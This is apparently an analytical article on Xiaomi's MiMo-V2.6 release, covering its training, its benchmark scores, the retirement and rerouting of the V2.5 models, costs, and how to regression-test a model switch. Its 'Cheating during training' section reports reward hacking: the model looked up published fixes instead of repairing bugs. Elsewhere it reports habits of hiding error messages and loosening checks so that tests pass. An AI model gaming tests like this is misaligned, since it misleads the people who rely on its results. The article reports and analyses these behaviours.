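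After RL, Xiaomi used a final round of imitation training to add skills that are hard to score automatically, such as developing long games and doing scientific research. The model writes its own text while a specialist model guides it token by token. Xiaomi used a similar method for V2.5, but the new version of the method can also start the model partway through a specialist's work and have it write only the next turn, to limit the effect of early mistakes.

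### How Xiaomi graded the attempts

Automated tests can show whether a program works, but they score a careful repair and a messy one the same. Xiaomi added groupwise grading, in which another AI model compares attempts at the same task, and used two versions for coding tasks.

For some tasks that the model usually solved, the grader studied earlier attempts and wrote a marking scheme in advance. It then gave each new attempt one score for the solution and one for the way the model had worked. The reward is the product:

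reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An attempt that passes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72, and one that fails always gets zero.

For the remaining coding tasks, the grader evaluated all the attempts at a task together during training. This version of the grader works with each attempt's advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write similar text, and a negative one makes it less likely.

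In a hypothetical group of five attempts to fix a bug, attempts 1, 2 and 3 pass the tests, and 4 and 5 fail. If the reward depends only on test results, the average reward is 0.6, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.6.

The grader then detects that attempt 3 copied a published solution. That attempt's reward drops to 0, which lowers the average to 0.4. The two legitimate passes now have advantages of 0.6, and the other three attempts have −0.4.

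Next, the grader compares the honest passes. Attempt 1 is a small, precise repair and gets a quality factor of 1. Attempt 2 also changes unrelated code and gets 0.5. Multiplying the advantages by these factors gives 0.6 and 0.3, a total of 0.9. The total was 1.2 before, so the software multiplies both by 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.33 to restore it:

| Attempt | Result | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage after grading |
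|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes with a precise repair | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | passes but changes unrelated code | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | passes by copying the solution | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | fails | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | fails | −0.6 | −0.4 |

With tests alone, training would have encouraged the first three attempts equally. After grading, it pushes the model towards attempt 1 twice as strongly as towards attempt 2, and away from copying. The real runs used 16 attempts per group, and Xiaomi capped the last multiplication so that no attempt would get too much weight.

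Xiaomi tested this second version by training MiMo-V2.6-Flash on code with and without it. Without the grader, attempts quickly became longer, and the success rate stopped improving steadily. The model also picked up habits that help a program pass tests but make it harder to maintain, such as hiding error messages and loosening checks on input. With the grader, it tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request. Programmers who use MiMo may notice this behavior as much as the higher scores, though Xiaomi did not compare V2.6's habits with V2.5's.

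### Cheating during training

The copied solution in the example reflects a problem Xiaomi found in early experiments, where MiMo often looked for existing answers when it was supposed to repair a bug itself. In one case, the task was to fix an error in the testing tool pytest. The model installed a newer version, in which the error no longer occurred, and read its source code.

Letting a model look up published repairs during training teaches it to search for answers instead of solving problems, though looking one up would often be sensible in ordinary work. Xiaomi therefore cut the training environments off from the network and removed leftover files that gave away solutions. It also had another AI agent look for ways to cheat and closed the gaps the agent found, repeating this until the agent found no more. Xiaomi had already included examples in mid-training in which the model recognises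 such a shortcut and corrects itself.

Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts during the final runs. With about 750,000 attempts per model, that could still mean up to 15,000 cases per model, plus any that went undetected. Xiaomi gives no comparable rate for the V2.5 models, so it is unclear whether the V2.6 models cheat less.

### Scores on the same tests

Xiaomi's retirement page begins with the statement that the new version has "comprehensively outperformed the old version". The sentence introduces the June retirements as well as the October ones, and it cites no tests. The technical report makes it possible to check the claim for one of the two pairs, because it has scores for MiMo-V2.5-Pro and both new models on the same versions of 15 tests:

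| Test | What the model has to do | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Pro | V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | long software development tasks | 19.0 | 71.9 | 67.9 |
| ProgramBench | rebuild a program without its source code | 12.5 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| MiMo Code Bench | varied coding tasks | 40.4 | 63.2 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | workflows across business applications | 16.0 | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | long tasks with many tools | 49.1 | 76.9 | 73.6 |
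| GDPval-AA 2.1 | professional work products | 1107 | 1673 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | long professional tasks | 13.2 | 31.6 | 27.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | work on a command line | 1.5 | 34.9 | 28.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | the same, older version | 65.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| JobBench | work that experts want to delegate | 25.0 | 62.0 | 61.2 |
| CyberGym | trigger known security flaws | 40.0 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
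| MiMo Cyber Bench | security tasks | 0.0 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
| ExploitGym | turn flaws into working attacks | 0.2 | 17.8 | 6.0 |
| ExploitBench | get through the stages of an attack | 16.6 | 47.9 | 25.3 |
| SEC Bench Pro | reproduce complex flaws from bug reports | 17.7 | 66.3 | 47.5 |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro beats MiMo-V2.5-Pro on all 15 tests. GDPval-AA is a rating, and the other tests are scored out of 100. Among those, the smallest gain is 14 points, on ProgramBench. The cheaper MiMo-V2.6-Flash also beats MiMo-V2.5-Pro on every test for which Flash has a score.

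The security results show that some of the gains depend on how closely a test resembles the training. In RL, the model practised one kind of security task, finding an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. CyberGym tests the same skill, and the Pro score rose from 40.0 to 94.0. ExploitGym requires a working attack, which takes further steps, and the score reached only 17.8. Developers whose work resembles the training tasks will probably notice the largest difference.

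DeepSWE gives an idea of which part of the training helped most, because Xiaomi also measured it before and after the RL run:

| DeepSWE v1.1 score | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before the RL run | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| After the RL run | 72.6 | 65.7 |
| Finished model | 71.9 | 67.9 |

The RL run therefore accounts for the rise from 58.4 to 72.6, but the improvement over MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scored 19.0, is much larger. If Xiaomi measured all these scores in the same way, about three quarters of the gain between the two Pro models came before the RL run, which is the main subject of its report. That earlier gain must have come from mid-training, the short round of training on example answers that followed it, or changes to the base model. Xiaomi does not separate these effects. The final round of imitation lowered the Pro model's score on this test by 0.7 points and raised the Flash model's by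 2.2.

### The smaller model, and what Xiaomi did not test

The technical report has no scores for the smaller MiMo-V2.5, so it has no such comparison between that model and the one its users were moved to.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash is very probably better than MiMo-V2.5 at agent tasks. It beats MiMo-V2.5-Pro by wide margins, and MiMo-V2.5 was at most slightly ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro on the tests where both have scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, MiMo-V2.5 scored 65.8 (LLM Stats, *Model Comparison*) and MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 68.4 (LLM Stats).

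There is much less evidence on how the new models compare with MiMo-V2.5 at handling images and sound, which were the main reason to choose the older model. LLM Stats lists MiMo-V2.5 at 77.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions that involve images, and at 81.0 on a test of reading scientific charts. The technical report includes neither test, but it does include two others that depend on visual skill. On OSWorld-Verified, in which a model operates a computer, MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 80.8 and the Pro model 82.0. On Xiaomi's own test of turning designs and requests into visual work such as websites, they scored 71.5 and 72.3. The report gives no V2.5 score for either test, so these results show that the new models can use images, but not whether they do it better than MiMo-V2.5.

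Xiaomi reports no audio test. A company that used MiMo-V2.5 to summarise recorded phone calls had no published score from which to judge whether the replacement would be better or worse.

The report also has no V2.6 scores for mathematics, general knowledge, creative writing or translation. It omits GraphWalks, a test of very long inputs on which MiMo-V2.5-Pro had done much better than its predecessor. The new models were trained on contexts of up to a million tokens, so they may well have improved on long inputs.

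The comparison therefore contains no declines, but it covers few of the areas where a decline would be most likely. Xiaomi's February update of MiMo-V2-Flash made that model better at using tools and worse at creative writing. The V2.6 training focused even more on agents and could have had a similar effect. "Comprehensively outperformed" is a fair description of the Pro model's results on agent tasks, but Xiaomi has not shown that it also applies to images, sound or ordinary writing.

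### Scores that look comparable but are not

Developers looking for the missing comparisons could easily compare scores from different tests, which can be misleading. On Terminal-Bench, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scores 68.4 on version 2.0, 65.2 on version 2.1 and 1.5 on version 4.0. The new Pro model scores 34.9 on version 4.0, more than twenty times the older model's score on that version. Someone who compared that 34.9 with the older model's 68.4 on version 2.0 would wrongly conclude that performance had halved.

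The score of 66.2 on SWE-bench Verified in the technical report is for MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, which did not replace either of the retired models. Xiaomi made this far smaller model for researchers by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on MiMo's output. Because the names are similar, readers could mistake its score for a replacement model's and conclude that the replacement does worse than MiMo-V2.5-Pro, for which Xiaomi lists 78.9.

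LLM Stats appears to list the wrong score for MiMo-V2.5-Pro on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its figure of 66.7, against 91.9 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, matches Xiaomi's score for the base model, before the final stages of training. The finished model is probably much closer to Gemini than the listing suggests.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines the results of several tests into one number, has the same problem. Franzen reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on its release. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 54 in April 2026 but 26 on version 4.3 of the index, so the new model appears either eight points worse or 20 points better, depending on which score is used for comparison.

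The 54 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), which ranked MiMo-V2.5-Pro tied for first place among models with public weights. The model did not change between its scores of 54 and 26, so the drop must come mostly from changes to the index. Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models improve, and harder tests lower every model's score. The apparent eight-point drop from 54 to the new model's 46 therefore does not mean that the new model is worse.

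The 26 is the better of the two scores for comparison. Version 4.3 of the index includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a version of AutomationBench, on which MiMo-V2.5-Pro also did badly in Xiaomi's own testing. A gain of 20 points, from 26 to 46, would fit the other results. But Franzen refers only to the "latest scoring methodology" without giving a version number, so the 46 probably comes from version 4.3 too, though this is not certain.

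Later versions of the index may not settle the matter. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who keeps an online gallery of model designs, already uses version 5.0. Artificial Analysis's current pages for MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiMo-V2.5 mark both models as deprecated and show no index score.

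## Notice, automatic rerouting and shutdown in October 2026

Xiaomi announced the retirement of MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro 17 days after releasing their replacements, and the old names stopped working 12 days later.

| Step | Beijing time | New York time |
|---|---|---|
| Release of MiMo-V2.6 | early hours of 22 September | afternoon of 21 September |
| Retirement notice | 9 October | 8 or 9 October |
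| Start of rerouting | 18:00 on 14 October | 06:00 on 14 October |
| Old names stop working | 10:00 on 21 October | 22:00 on 20 October |

The time difference explains why Franzen dates the release of MiMo-V2.6 to 21 September and Chinese news sites date it to the 22nd.

### How much warning developers had

Xiaomi issued the earliest known notice on 9 October, according to *小米发布 MiMo-V2.5-Pro 模型下线通知，可替换为 V2.6 版本* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (IT Home). Developers therefore had five days before rerouting and 12 before the shutdown, unless Xiaomi had contacted some of them earlier by text message or email.

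Xiaomi's English retirement page also lists 9 October as its latest update. That date alone would be weak evidence, because a page can change after it first appears and Xiaomi's update dates are not always right. For example, its reference page for one API format lists 20 September as the update date but includes a sample reply timestamped 00:17 on 22 September, Beijing time.

Twelve days' notice is slightly less than the two weeks that OpenAI and Google promise even for preview models. As in June, developers could compare the old and new models through Xiaomi's API only until rerouting began. Because 9 October was a Friday, a team working Monday to Friday had only two full days, Monday and Tuesday, before the switch on Wednesday.

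Developers could have started earlier, since both generations were available together for 22 days, but for the first 17 days they had no date to work towards. After releasing MiMo-V2.5-Pro in April, Xiaomi waited 39 days before rerouting requests for the previous Pro model, so a developer who expected the same pace would have planned for the end of October.

In the notice, Xiaomi explained the timing by saying that the V2.6 models were fully available and running stably. It recommended moving to them as soon as possible for their stronger reasoning and better value. On its retirement page, Xiaomi also advised developers to check their bills for models about to retire. This is useful for a company with many programs, because a bill can reveal a forgotten program that still uses an old model name.

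The notice may not have reached everyone who needed it. In May 2026, developers could log in to Xiaomi's API platform only with a personal account. If that was still true in October, a text message or email meant for a company would have gone to the employee who registered the account, and that person might have changed jobs since.

Many people also used MiMo through other companies, including OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. According to Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, MiMo V2.5 was handling about 9.9 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in late August, the third-highest total of any model there. OpenRouter's customers did not need a Xiaomi account, so they would have depended on OpenRouter or the news for warning of the shutdown. Some of their requests may have gone to other companies that hosted the public weights, and Xiaomi's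 shutdown would not have affected those.

The news spread beyond China fairly quickly. Amplifying gave the exact shutdown time in a summary that it last checked on 12 October, three days after the notice.

### What happened to requests for the old names

During the rerouting stage, Xiaomi sent requests for `mimo-v2.5-pro` to MiMo-V2.6-Pro and requests for `mimo-v2.5` to MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and billed them at the new models' rates. IT之家 reports that Xiaomi had kept its V2.5 API prices for the new generation, so the price per token did not change.

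Xiaomi's English page gives two starting times for this stage, 10:00 on 14 October in the table and 18:00 in the note below it. The later time is very probably right. IT之家 (2026) reproduced the table in Chinese on the day of the shutdown, with 18:00 in both places, and the site's report of the original notice also gives 18:00. The 10:00 may be a copying mistake, since the shutdown time in the next column is also 10:00.

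The eight hours made no difference to most applications, but they could matter to a researcher who collected answers on 14 October and needs to know which model produced them. The safest solution is to leave out answers collected between 10:00 and 18:00 Beijing time (02:00 to 10:00 UTC).

Rerouting could also change the model in the middle of a conversation. Xiaomi's API does not let a program continue from an earlier response by giving its ID, so the program sends the conversation so far with every request, and whichever model is in service at that moment answers. An agent partway through a task at 18:00 on 14 October would have continued with a different model, which would have been given the old model's messages and tool results.

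For tasks with tools, Xiaomi recommends sending back the model's earlier reasoning as well, so the new model might also have had to build on the old one's plans. This could realistically have happened in the kind of work Xiaomi advertised. A task as long as its 11.5-hour video editor demonstration, started at 09:00 Beijing time on the day of the switch, would have changed models after nine hours.

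The second stage began at 10:00 on 21 October, when requests for either old name started to return an error. Xiaomi does not specify which error. Xiaomi's *Error Codes* (2026), last updated in May, has no separate code for a retired model. The closest match is code 400, for an invalid request, because its suggested solutions include checking whether the model exists. Anthropic's API returns code 404 for a retired model, but Xiaomi uses that code when a model or address does not support images.

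If the code was 400, it would not have made the cause clear, because Xiaomi also uses that code for badly formatted requests, missing settings and values outside the permitted range. A developer who had missed the notice might first have looked for a mistake in the program, unless the error message mentioned the model name.

Automatic retries would not have helped, because a request with a retired model name would fail every time. Many programs respond to an error by waiting and sending the request again, which Xiaomi recommends when there are too many requests or its servers are overloaded.

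### Which model replaced which

| Old name | Replacement | New types of input | Change in default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mimo-v2.5-pro` | `mimo-v2.6-pro` | images, video, audio | none |
| `mimo-v2.5` | `mimo-v2.6-flash` | none | higher output limit |

Developers could easily get the new name wrong when updating their code. Changing the 5 to a 6 works for `mimo-v2.5-pro`, but it turns `mimo-v2.5` into `mimo-v2.6`, which is not in Xiaomi's API reference. The reference lists only `mimo-v2.6-flash`, `mimo-v2.6-pro` and `mimo-v2.6-pro-ultraspeed`, a faster version of the Pro model. Xiaomi did not reroute either old name to the faster version.

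The October retirement did not include every model with V2.5 in its name. Xiaomi's speech models, such as `mimo-v2.5-tts`, are not on the list.

Only users of the Pro model gained new types of input, because MiMo-V2.5 was already omnimodal. The headline of TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026) accurately describes both replacements as multimodal, but it could give the impression that users of both models gained new types of input.

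Rerouting requests for the Pro model could affect applications whose developers had never planned to process images with it. Before rerouting, sending an image to MiMo-V2.5-Pro produced an error. A developer could have used that error to sort requests, by trying the Pro model first and sending anything it rejected to MiMo-V2.5. From 14 October, the first attempt would presumably have succeeded, so every image would have gone to the more expensive model.

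Some developers had chosen MiMo-V2.5 only because the Pro model could not handle images. Rerouting sent their requests to MiMo-V2.6-Flash, so they had to change the model name to `mimo-v2.6-pro` themselves to use the stronger model with images.

### What happened to the settings in a request

As in June, Xiaomi kept the settings a developer had specified and used the new model's defaults for the rest. The only default that differed between MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash was the output limit. The three requests below show how the rules worked.

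The first has no settings at all:

```json
{
  "model": "mimo-v2.5",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Write a history of tea."}
  ]
}
```

Rerouting raised the maximum response length, including reasoning, from 32,768 tokens with MiMo-V2.5 to 131,072 with MiMo-V2.6-Flash. That is an increase from about 24,000 English words to about 96,000, based on the ratio of words to tokens in Xiaomi's sample reply.

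Developers who set no limit now get the highest one Xiaomi accepts. Long answers are therefore less likely to be cut off, but a model that rambles or gets stuck can run up a larger bill.

This was the second change in four months for developers who had started on `mimo-v2-flash`. The June move halved their default limit, and the October move then quadrupled it.

The second request sets its own limit:

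```json
{
  "model": "mimo-v2.5",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Write a history of tea."}
  ],
  "max_completion_tokens": 4000
}
```

Here the limit stayed at 4,000. A developer could keep the old default in the same way, by setting `max_completion_tokens` to 32768.

The third request sets a low temperature, as a developer might for a program that sorts emails:

```json
{
  "model": "mimo-v2.5",
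  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Is this email a complaint? 'My kettle arrived broken.'"}
  ],
  "temperature": 0.2
}
```

The request leaves thinking mode on, so Xiaomi ignored the 0.2 setting and used its fixed values, a temperature of 1.0 and a `top_p` of 0.95. The 0.2 had no effect on MiMo-V2.5 either, so this rule is not new, although Xiaomi includes it in its notes on the October rerouting.

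For the temperature of 0.2 to apply, the developer had to turn off thinking mode by adding `"thinking": {"type": "disabled"}`. The setting then applied on both the old model and the new one.

| Request for `mimo-v2.5` | Before rerouting | After rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| No output limit | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Output limit of 4,000 | 4,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Temperature 0.2, thinking on | 1.0 | 1.0 |
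| Temperature 0.2, thinking off | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Xiaomi described the settings for `mimo-v2.5-pro` as fully adapted, as it had for two of the models in June. The Pro model's default limit was already 131,072 tokens, so the switch would not have changed the limit or temperature for any of the three requests.

Xiaomi also accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI's newer Responses API and Anthropic's API, so developers can reuse programs written for either. The output limit is `max_output_tokens` in the Responses format and `max_tokens` in Anthropic's. Xiaomi mentions only `max_completion_tokens` on its retirement page, but its reference for the Responses format lists the same two defaults, so the default presumably rose in that format too.

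### Whether developers could tell which model had answered

Every response from Xiaomi's API includes a `model` field, which Xiaomi defines as the model that generated the response. In Xiaomi's sample reply to a request for `mimo-v2.6-pro`, the field contains that name.

By this definition, a request for `mimo-v2.5-pro` on 15 October should have returned `mimo-v2.6-pro` in the field. However, Xiaomi does not say how it filled in the field during rerouting, and it could have copied the name from the request. This can no longer be tested because the old names now return errors. Developers who saved complete responses from that week can check whether the field contains the new name. If it does, they can separate the two models' answers exactly. Otherwise, they have to rely on the time of each response.

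Asking the model which version it was would probably not have helped. Xiaomi recommends starting each conversation with an instruction that calls the model "MiMo", without a version number, and gives its knowledge cutoff as December 2024. Xiaomi's examples for MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Pro used the same wording, so a model that follows the instruction would give the same name and cutoff in both generations.

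Differences between the models are better clues to which one answered a request. A request for `mimo-v2.5-pro` that included an image should have failed before the switch and worked after it. For `mimo-v2.5` requests, the length of the response can sometimes identify the model. If the developer set no limit, a response of more than 32,768 tokens must have come from MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and one that stopped at exactly 32,768 with `length` as the reason almost certainly came from MiMo-V2.5. Most responses are much too short for this check to work.

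### Coding tools

Many programmers use MiMo through a coding tool instead of writing API requests themselves. The tool may keep the model name in a settings file on the programmer's computer. Xiaomi cannot edit that file, so it could only update its instructions.

In its guide to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Xiaomi now tells users to put `model = "mimo-v2.6-pro"` in this file. Someone who had set up Codex with `mimo-v2.5-pro` might not have noticed the week of rerouting. From 21 October, Codex would have received no answers until they changed the model name.

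The context window in the guide is the same as for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The guide also sets the reasoning effort to `high`, but this doesn't make the model think harder than `low` would. Of the eight effort levels Xiaomi's API accepts, `none` turns thinking mode off and the other seven turn it on in the same way.

To send images through OpenCode, another coding agent, users must add `image` to the list of inputs it allows for a model such as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to Xiaomi's guide. A programmer who had set up OpenCode for the text-only Pro model therefore probably could not send screenshots during the week of rerouting, even though the new model could read them.

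It is unclear how many tools and applications failed on 21 October. TechNode's report appeared less than six hours after the shutdown and relied on IT之家, which cited Xiaomi's documentation. Neither site quotes developers or mentions outages.

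## What the change meant for applications: cost, behaviour and testing

Xiaomi charged the same price per token for the new models as for the old ones. Developers who used the Pro model for long tasks probably paid more anyway, because MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost more than twice as much per task as its predecessor in tests by Artificial Analysis.

### Prices per token

| US dollars per million tokens, input / output | At the launch of V2.5 | From May 2026 | V2.6 replacement |
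|---|---|---|---|
| Pro model | $1.00 / $3.00 | $0.435 / $0.87 | $0.435 / $0.87 |
| Smaller model | $0.40 / $2.00 | $0.14 / $0.28 | $0.14 / $0.28 |

The launch prices are from an older version of Xiaomi's *Pricing and Rate Limits*. Xiaomi cut them in May 2026 and kept the lower prices for the new generation. It still charged $0.14 and $0.28 for MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 4 December, according to ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

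The price cut also reduced the added cost of the June retirement. In the earlier example of a million requests moving from MiMo-V2-Flash to MiMo-V2.5, the bill rises from $250 to $280 at the reduced prices, rather than to $1,400. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per request, it rises to $560.

Xiaomi charges much less for input it has already processed. An agent sends the whole conversation with every request, and Xiaomi can reuse stored results for the part that has not changed. For MiMo-V2.5-Pro, this cached input cost $0.0036 per million tokens, less than 1% of the normal price. IT之家 reports a 99% discount on cached input for MiMo-V2.6.

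The stored work depends on the model's weights, so a conversation that was under way when rerouting began presumably lost the discount on its next request. With 500,000 tokens of history, the input for that request would have cost about 22 cents instead of 0.2 cents. The difference is trivial for one conversation, but a company running thousands of agents at 18:00 on 14 October might have noticed it on its bill.

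### Why equal prices can mean different bills

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task if models use different numbers of tokens. Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* makes this point about Artificial Analysis's cost figures, which measure the cost of running a model on a whole test.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, costs $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens at every level of reasoning effort. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, the average task costs $0.14 at the low setting, where the model generates about 4,000 tokens, and $1.40 at the maximum, where it generates about 39,000.

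The same company has measured both MiMo Pro models on version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index. The figures for the new model come from Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*:

| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 26 | 46 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 112 million | 140 million |
| Average cost per task | $0.05 | $0.13 |

The new model wrote 25% more tokens, but its cost per task was about 2.6 times as high. The extra output alone probably can't explain the increase. MiMo-V2.5-Pro wrote about 30,000 tokens per task, which cost 2.6 cents, or roughly half of the total cost per task. If the new model's output per task also grew by 25%, that output cost about 3.3 cents, and input must have cost nearly 10 cents.

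A likely reason is that the new model takes more turns or reads more material. Each time an agent calls a tool, the result and everything before it become input for the next request. However, the cost figures are weighted averages across ten tests, so output could have grown faster on the tests that carry the most weight.

At these averages, 100,000 tasks a month would cost $13,000 instead of $5,000. The index consists of difficult tasks, many of them for agents, so the cost of running an application that answers short questions could change much less, or not at all.

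A more expensive attempt can still be the cheaper way to get a task done. If a developer can detect failures and try again, and each attempt is independent, then:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Developers whose applications already worked well had the most to lose on price. If an attempt costs 5 cents with the old model and 13 cents with the new one, and their success rates match their AutomationBench scores of 16% and 53.1%, each success costs about 31 cents with the old model and 24 cents with the new one. On a routine task that both models complete 95% of the time, each success costs about 5.3 cents with the old model and 13.7 cents with the new one.

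The new model was still cheap compared with its competitors. GPT-5.6 Terra at its maximum setting scored 42 on the same index, four points below MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and cost more than ten times as much per task.

The rise in token use fits what Xiaomi saw in training. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, scores on three tests generally rose with the number of tokens during reinforcement learning. Xiaomi tried to limit the growth in tokens with a length penalty. For tasks the model solved often enough, the software took a reference length from the successful attempts and reduced the reward for successes that were much longer. Because the reference came from the model's own attempts, the penalty could slow the growth without holding the model to the length of V2.5's answers.

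This may have disappointed some customers, since Xiaomi had promoted MiMo-V2.5-Pro partly for using few tokens. On ClawEval, an agent test, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 64% with about 70,000 tokens per task. Xiaomi said this was 40 to 60% fewer than three leading American models needed for similar results, The Decoder reported at the time.

There is no comparable measurement for the smaller pair because Artificial Analysis lists no cost per task or token count for MiMo-V2.5. Developers who used that model would have to compare their own bills from before and after 14 October, ideally as cost per task, so that heavier use isn't mistaken for a more expensive model.

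### Longer and slower answers

For users of `mimo-v2.5` who had set no output limit, the switch also raised the most that one answer could cost. At $0.28 per million output tokens:

| Default limit | Maximum output cost of one answer |
|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens (MiMo-V2.5) | $0.009 |
| 131,072 tokens (MiMo-V2.6-Flash) | $0.037 |

If the model got stuck and ran to the limit in 10,000 requests, the output would cost about $367 instead of $92.

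The wait may be a bigger problem than the cost. On 4 December, ModelIndex.ai measured Xiaomi's service for MiMo-V2.6-Flash at 29 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer that reaches the new limit takes about 75 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the old limit. A program that times out after ten minutes would receive neither answer in full, but Xiaomi might still charge for the tokens.

The new Pro model has also lost most of the speed advantage it had at launch, when Franzen reported 134 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis has since listed it at 51 tokens per second, compared with 48 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro with thinking mode on. If the new model writes 25% more per task, it takes about 12 minutes to produce its output, compared with about 10 and a half for the old model.

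### Research on changes behind a model name

The best-known study of how a hosted model changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions.

The coding part of the study is more relevant to applications. The researchers gave the models 50 easy programming problems and checked whether the output would run without edits. For GPT-4, the share that ran fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one.

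A program that ran the June answers directly would have failed nine times out of ten, even though a person reading them would probably have found them fine. Similarly, a program that expects a bare number from MiMo could break if the new model adds a sentence of explanation, even when the number is right.

Later work has concentrated on detecting a change that nobody has announced. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat it as a statistical comparison between two sets of answers, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. Their test scores the similarity of each pair of answers, for example by counting the positions at which both have the same character. It then computes:

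difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same model, answers in A should resemble those in B about as much as they resemble each other, so the result should be close to zero. With invented similarities of 0.40 within A, 0.42 within B and 0.31 between them, the result is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.20. The researchers then calculate how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

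With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical altered model about three times out of four. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's published weights.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text struggled to detect small changes, such as a compressed version of the same model, and providers that substituted another model for only some requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) instead used the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. Its method requests a single token repeatedly and averages the probabilities. It could detect a model changed by one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

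Most MiMo users did not need to detect the October switch, since Xiaomi had announced it. Detection methods could help a researcher who has many saved answers to the same few prompts from mid-October but doesn't know which model wrote them. The researcher could run the public weights of both generations for comparison. But these methods only show that the answers come from a different model. A developer has to test an application on its own tasks to find out whether it has got better or worse.

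### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Developers usually test a change of model with a paired regression test. They collect tasks from the application, decide in advance what counts as a pass, run both models on every task, and compare the results task by task.

Suppose a company has 200 tasks from its customer service system. The old model passes 150 and the new one 162:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
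|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 144 | 6 |
| **Old model fails** | 18 | 32 |

The 144 tasks that both models pass and the 32 that both fail say nothing about which is better. The comparison depends on the other 24, of which the new model fixes 18 and breaks 6. If the models were equally good, each of these 24 tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is:

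p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] ÷ 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 ÷ 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

Here C(24,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 24. A result this uneven would occur by chance about 2.3% of the time, so the new model is probably better at this kind of task.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Someone who treated the totals, 150 and 162 out of 200, as two separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.15 and might conclude that there was no clear difference.

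The switch can still be unsafe when the p-value is small, because the p-value is calculated with every task counted equally. Six tasks that used to work now fail, and the developer has to read those failures to see how serious they are. The company may not mind a few awkwardly worded replies. But if all six are refunds to the wrong customer, it should not use the new model until it has fixed the problem, however many other tasks have improved.

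Some of the six failures may also be bad luck, because a model that passes a task 90% of the time still fails one run in ten. To check, the developer can rerun each task five times. A model with a 90% pass rate would fail all five reruns only once in 100,000 cases, so five failures in a row point to a real change.

Running the old model twice on the whole set before the switch also helps. If its second run fails five or six tasks that its first run passed, six such failures with the new model are no reason for alarm.

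Even if the new model broke none of the 200 tasks, the true rate of new failures could be as high as about 1.5%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 200 tries (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For an application that handles a million similar requests a month, that would mean up to 15,000 new failures. Developers therefore need extra tests for the mistakes that would do the most harm, instead of relying on a random sample.

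### Whether developers had time for such a test

During the week of rerouting, a developer who had saved the old model's results could still run the new model on the same tasks and fill in the table above. A developer without saved results could measure how well the new model did, but could not tell which of its failures were new.

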